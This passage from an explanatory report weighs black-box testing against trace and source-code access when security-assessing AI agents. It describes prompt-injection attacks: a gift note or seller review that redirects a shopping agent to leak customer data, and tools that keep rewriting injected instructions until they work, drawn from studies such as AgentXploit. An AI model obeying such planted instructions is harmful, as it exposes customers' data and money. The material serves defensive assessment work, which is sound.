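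A fix can substantially slow an agent or reduce the number of ordinary tasks it completes. In Li's tests with ten models, ShellPlan cut successful attacks from 62 of 90 to none, but completed ordinary tasks fell from 93 of 100 to 74. Smaller models accounted for most of the losses, while the six leading models completed all 36 of their standard programming tasks. With another language model as the guard, the agents completed 87 of 100 tasks and six attacks succeeded, but the guard took about six seconds per task, compared with about a millisecond for ShellPlan. Li designed ShellPlan, so independent tests would be useful.

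A simpler fix can also have a drawback that is easy to miss. In the replay of the GitHub attacks, removing hidden comments from the text stopped every attack that had succeeded, but it also removed every legitimate instruction that developers had put in such comments.

Once the fix passes, the operator should keep the attack, its variants and the normal tasks as a fixed set of tests to rerun whenever the code, prompt, settings or model changes.

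### Wording the findings

The table summarises how much each kind of evidence can support, and so how firmly an assessor can word a finding.

| Claim | Black-box tests | Traces | Code | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker can exploit the flaw in the deployed version | One verified success proves it | A recorded success supports it, if the trace is reliable | Makes it plausible | Proves it and can identify the cause |
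| The flaw extends to these other paths | Prove it for each path attacked successfully | Can show other calls that ran without the check | Lists paths with the same defect | Proves it for the paths tested; the others remain probable |
| No further path of this kind exists | Can't establish it | Can't establish it | Supports it for the code reviewed, under stated assumptions | Gives stronger support, with the same kinds of condition |
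| The fix removes the cause | Show that the attacks tried no longer work | Can show what stopped each attack | Shows whether the new check covers the known paths | Gives good support for the version tested |

A report should separate suspicious code from demonstrated attacks. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* distinguishes three levels of finding: a sensitive operation, a reproduced behaviour, and a vulnerability, which also depends on who can trigger the behaviour and what harm it does. An unchecked alarm from a static analyser belongs at the lowest level, however serious its label.

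For the address tool, the assessor could write a confirmed finding like this:

> The assessor confirmed that a signed-in customer can change the delivery address on another customer's order. Using two test accounts on the live service (release 4.7.2, configuration 31, model version recorded in the appendix), the assessor changed the address on Ben's order from Ana's account in 9 of 10 sessions and verified each change by signing in as Ben. The address tool does not check who owns the order.

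The look-up tool's code has the same defect, but the model refused to use it on Ben's order. Until the assessor sends the call directly, the finding is only probable:

> **Probable.** A customer may be able to read another customer's order. In release 4.7.2, neither the look-up tool nor the functions it calls check who owns the order. The model refused all 20 requests for another customer's order, so the assessor has not seen a leak. Sending the tool call directly in an isolated copy would show whether the tool returns the order.

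The refund tool needs more cautious wording, because the payment service may have its own check:

> **Untested (not a pass).** The assessor does not know whether a customer can get a refund on another customer's order. The refund tool has no ownership check, but the payment service may have one. The assessor did not test this on the live service because a successful attempt would have paid out real money.

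A verdict of "probable" should always come with a reason and a test that could change it. "Untested" entries belong in the main list of findings, because a reader who sees only confirmed findings may assume everything else was safe.

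## Deciding how much access to give the assessor

With the source code, the shop's assessor found the missing ownership check, two more tools with the same defect and a mistake in the first fix. But the shop had to disclose its code and pay for the hours the assessor spent learning it. Whether giving access is worthwhile depends on how many flaws it exposes that outside tests would miss and how much time it saves. The best measurements come from ordinary software.

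### Four techniques on a medical-records system

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, applied four techniques to OpenMRS, an open-source web application for medical records with almost four million lines of code. In systematic manual testing, testers wrote and ran 131 test cases based on an industry security standard. In exploratory manual testing, 62 students chose where to look for flaws based on their knowledge and earlier results. Dynamic scanners attacked the running application automatically, and static scanners searched its source code, which the other three techniques did not use.

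| Technique | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Found by no other technique | Average flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Dynamic scanners | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static scanners | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The static scanners found by far the most flaws, but most of these were minor. In 233 of the 823, a function didn't properly restrict the requests it accepted. Exploratory testing found more of the severe flaws, including 119 of the 150 severe injection flaws, in which the application treats an attacker's input as code or commands.

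For OpenMRS, neither the static scanners nor the three outside techniques could replace the other. Together they found 329 severe flaws, with almost no overlap between techniques. An assessor with only the static scanners would have missed 187 of these flaws, and one with only the outside techniques would have missed at least 141.

The hourly rates are less reliable because they come from student teams, who tested only part of the application for a course. When Elder and colleagues ran the static scanners themselves, they found an estimated 18 to 32 flaws per hour, although a thorough job took over 20 hours per scanner. An earlier study of three smaller medical systems had the opposite ranking. Static scanning found 2.78 to 32.40 flaws per hour, and exploratory testing found at most 0.40. The two studies may also have counted flaws differently.

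OpenMRS is conventional software, and the study predates current AI tools. The study also compares source-only review with black-box testing but leaves out source-informed assessment, so we can't tell what the 62 students would have found if they had also been able to read the code.

### Comparisons involving AI agents

One could measure directly how much access to the code helps by giving equally skilled assessors the same agent, some with its code and some without. The available studies don't do this, but they give some idea of what traces add and where code might help.

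A trace can show that a failed injection attempt still changed what the agent did. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool that records which tools an agent calls and in what order. The tool starts with simple injected instructions, rewrites them, and keeps any version that leads to a new sequence of calls to rewrite further. In the shop, a gift note that made the agent look up a second order would be worth rewriting further, even if Ana got her usual reply.

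The researchers tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and report "33% additional efficacy" over a black-box method when the agent used GPT-4.1. Not all of this gain came from the call sequences, because VeriGrey also rewrites instructions so that the attacker's task looks like a necessary step in the user's task. But the tool did clearly worse when the researchers turned off its use of call sequences.

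*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback on the same benchmark, using an automated attacker that revised each injection up to 50 times. One version of the attacker received the agent's replies and traces, while the other received only whether each attempt had succeeded. The first version's success rate rose from 48.0% to 79.2%, and the second's from 46.2% to 69.1%. Traces alone probably account for less than the final ten-point gap, because the second version also lacked the agent's replies, which an outsider would normally see.

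In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues gave the system the source code of 12 open-source agent projects containing 72 known flaws. One program read the code and listed possible attack paths. Another attacked a running copy using only the inputs available to an attacker, and a separate check tested whether the attack had worked. The system found and exploited 59.3% of the flaws on average. When given a description of the flaw, it exploited 88.0%. In the run they examined in detail, 20 of the 29 failures came from the first program missing the attack path.

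Having the code doesn't guarantee that an assessor will find a flaw. One of the projects, AutoGPT, had a function that copied code from a web address chosen by the model. The function added the user's GitHub name and key to the address, so an attacker who controlled the address could collect them. OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent that the researchers used for comparison, opened the file containing this function but didn't report the problem. Codex used the same model as AgentXploit but exploited only 38.4% of the flaws, or 46.3% with an equal budget for model use. The experiment had no version without the code, so it doesn't measure how much access helped.

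*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar gap for AI agents that test ordinary web applications. The agents exploited up to 90.0% of flaws when given accurate information about them, but found only about half by themselves. If finding flaws is the harder part, code could help a lot, since it shows an assessor where to look. But a description of a flaw is much more helpful than a repository that contains the flaw somewhere, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much code would help.

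It's easy to mistake other differences for an effect of access. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), for example, tests models with source code by asking whether a single function is vulnerable, and without it by having them attack a complete web application. A difference between the two scores could come entirely from the tasks.

The most striking figures come from Aikido, a company that sells AI-run penetration tests. Brown's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* covers more than 1,000 application tests. It claims that tests with source code found seven times as many high and critical vulnerabilities as grey-box tests, and needed 15 agent launches per finding rather than 31.

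Code access may not have caused the whole difference. Brown doesn't say whether Aikido tested the same applications with and without code, and customers who shared their code may have had larger or less secure applications. An agent with code might also report more suspected flaws that nobody could exploit, and each of its launches might take longer. Brown is a product marketing manager at Aikido, which benefits if customers grant more access.

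Practitioners who use source code tend to like having it. In SANS's *SEC536*, a course page on testing AI systems, a tester describes a team of sixteen that has worked with source code for 15 years. The team keeps the code at hand during a penetration test but doesn't review it for flaws, which the tester considers a different kind of work. The IBM team remarked that code sped up their analysis, but neither account includes a comparison with testing without code.

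### The costs of opening the code

The most obvious risk of sharing source code is that it exposes sensitive information. A repository can contain trade secrets, descriptions of unfixed flaws and passwords that somebody forgot to remove, and anyone who steals the assessor's copy gets all of it. The operator can reduce this risk by letting the assessor read and search the code on the operator's machine without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues propose similar protections for AI audits, including technical interfaces that limit what auditors can copy, secure rooms and legal agreements. These protections slow assessors down if they prevent them from using their own tools.

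Learning the code takes time because the assessor has to get the software running, work out which parts handle tool calls and permissions, and ask the developers about anything unclear. Brown argues that this work now takes almost no time because an AI agent can take in a whole codebase in seconds. That may be true of loading the text, but Liang and colleagues' system still missed more than a quarter of the known attack paths, and it needed much more computing time than Codex.

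Access to the code can also draw an assessor's attention away from faults in the deployment, such as the poorly isolated containers in both IBM tests. Only 12% of the ClawAudit findings in one sample were true, so an assessor with a week for the whole job could easily spend most of it on a static analyser's false alarms. It may help to set aside a fixed share of the time for testing the running system before anyone opens the repository.

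Finally, the operator may be unable to share everything. The shop can show its own orchestration code, but it probably has no right to the code of its model provider, payment service or courier. The assessor has to test those parts from outside, even in a source-informed assessment. The report should name them, because a reader might otherwise assume that "with source code" meant the code for the whole system.

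### Working out when code access pays off

If the code saves about the same amount of time on each finding, the assessor can estimate when it repays the time spent learning it:

break-even number of findings = setup time / hours saved per finding.

Suppose the assessor needs 16 hours to learn the shop's code. Finding and explaining a flaw takes an average of 7 hours without the code and 2.5 hours with it, so the code saves 4.5 hours per finding. The break-even number is 16 / 4.5, or about 3.6 findings. Three findings save 13.5 hours, which is less than the time spent learning the code, but a fourth brings the saving to 18 hours.

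These figures are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Situation | Setup time | Hours saved per finding | Code pays off from |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment, whole repository | 16 hours | 4.5 | Fourth finding |
| Same, but false alarms take 1.5 hours per real finding | 16 hours | 3.0 | Sixth finding |
| First assessment, only the code for three tools | 5 hours | 4.5 | Second finding |
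| Same assessor returns after a new release | 4 hours | 4.5 | First finding |

Setup time should include the hours that the operator's staff spend arranging access and answering questions. The time saved per finding is harder to estimate, and Elder and colleagues' hourly rates don't measure it because they compare different techniques. An assessor could instead time the first two or three findings made without code and estimate how much of that time the code would have saved.

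The formula also treats every finding as equally valuable. Code access might be worthwhile even if it saves no time, provided it reveals one flaw that lets customers refund each other's orders. It may be unnecessary for an agent with ten obvious flaws, since the operator could fix those before paying anyone to look for more.

### The debate about access for audits

Researchers have had a similar debate about AI audits, which regulators or the public may rely on. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. They also can't examine the system's parts separately, such as the model and its output filter. And a developer who knows what the auditors will ask could change the system's answers to those questions without fixing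 the underlying problem.

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging a program without being able to read or change its source code. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its planned AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than accessing its source code directly, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

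Much of their argument is about access to a model's weights, which allows stronger attacks and further training. The shop couldn't offer such access because another company runs its model. Their argument for sharing code and documentation applies more directly to agents. Auditors with this information can design better-targeted tests and trace problems back to the developers' decisions.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have, mainly because it lets auditors be sure that the behaviour they observe comes from the system itself. Other kinds of evidence are less conclusive. With an agent, for example, the code in the repository may not be the code that is running. Cen and Alur add that black-box tests are cheaper, don't reveal proprietary technology and still work after developers change the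 system's internals. An operator could therefore run the same tests after every release.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests are sometimes insufficient. Such tests can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they may not provide the evidence needed for a legal claim. Casper and colleagues agree that being able to query a system is useful. The two groups mainly disagree about how much further access auditors should usually get. Cen and Alur think full access to everything involved in building a system is often unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues want more access whenever an audit calls for closer scrutiny.

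Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The parties choose a starting assumption, decide who has to disprove it and agree how strong the evidence must be. Suppose a shop and its assessor assume that customers can't reach each other's orders. One leaked order disproves this, and the assessor can find it from outside. If they instead assume that customers can reach each other's orders, the shop has to disprove it. No number of failed attacks will do that, so the shop will probably have to show the assessor its code. They should therefore agree on the burden of proof before they negotiate access.

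The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits when regulators can obtain the source code of high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring or credit decisions. Under Article 74(13), a national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, can obtain the code by making a reasoned request, but only after it has exhausted the tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. It must also need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so it can't use this power until those requirements apply to the system.

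Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the information it has requested from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can ask for access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this power. Neither article helps an assessor hired by the shop. That assessor's access depends on the contract.

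### Opening access in stages

An operator can start with tests from outside the system, then add traces, and then share only the code needed to settle the remaining questions. This limits disclosure and setup time, and the early results help the operator judge whether the later stages are worthwhile.

In an outside test, the operator provides test accounts and an isolated copy of the agent. Before testing, the operator and the assessor write down what must never happen and what would count as proof that it did. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) does this for 46 attack scenarios in 10 real agent applications. In one scenario, the attacker is a seller in an online shop who can post a product review. The attacker tries to make a customer's shopping agent email them the customer's account and order details. A separate program then searches the outgoing mail for real customer data.

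The assessor sorts the results into confirmed flaws, attacks that demonstrably reached the agent but failed, and unresolved cases, such as timeouts. If many cases are unresolved, finding no confirmed flaws is a poor reason to stop.

**Traces and direct tool calls.** Next, the operator exports traces of the unresolved runs and sends fixed tool calls in the isolated copy. These steps resolve many doubts without anyone outside the company reading the code.

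**Selected code.** For each remaining question, the assessor asks for the code and settings that could answer it. The table shows how this might work for the shop.

| Open question | Evidence to try first | Code needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the gift note reach the model in the failed runs? | A trace with the finished prompt | No |
| Can the look-up tool give Ana's session Ben's order? | A fixed tool call in the isolated copy | No |
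| Can Ana get a refund on Ben's order? | A fixed tool call to the payment service's test environment | Only if the test environment lacks the live service's checks |
| Why does the address tool accept Ben's order? | The code for the tool and the dispatcher | Yes, a small part |
| What else can change an order? | A search of the whole repository, and a list of accounts that can write to the order database | Yes, all of it |

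The assessor should choose which files to read. If the shop's developers chose them, they might send only the address tool and leave out the dispatcher, where the program drops the customer's identity. They could do this in good faith, since they may not know where the defect is. A practical compromise is to let the assessor search the whole repository on the operator's machine but open files only as needed, with a log of the files opened.

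The last row of the table takes the most work, because a few selected files can't support a claim that nothing else can change an order. If the operator needs this assurance, the third stage becomes a full source-informed assessment. If the operator only wants to fix the known flaws, the assessor can stop once answering the remaining questions wouldn't change what the operator does next.

### When to start with the code

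Starting without the source code makes less sense if the agent's code is already public. Attackers can read it too, so withholding it from the assessor keeps nothing secret and makes the test less realistic. An in-house security engineer who already knows the code also has little reason to ignore it, because they need almost no time to set up.

The operator should also give the assessor the source code early if the agent can do serious damage that nobody can safely test, such as sending large payments through a service without a test environment, or if the operator already knows what happened in an incident and needs to find the cause quickly. In the insurer's case, more outside tests would have wasted time because they could never have distinguished the missing ownership check from the over-broad service account.

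An assessor who starts with the code should still follow Liang and colleagues' rule that an attack counts only if it goes through an input a real attacker could use. Otherwise, the assessor might report an attack that depends on a password from the repository, which a customer couldn't know.

Some operators have little code to share. If the shop had built its agent on another company's platform, it might own only a prompt, a list of tools and a few settings. It should share all of these at the start, along with the permissions of every account the agent uses. The assessor could then spend their time testing those permissions, and ask the platform's owner what the platform checks before it runs a tool.
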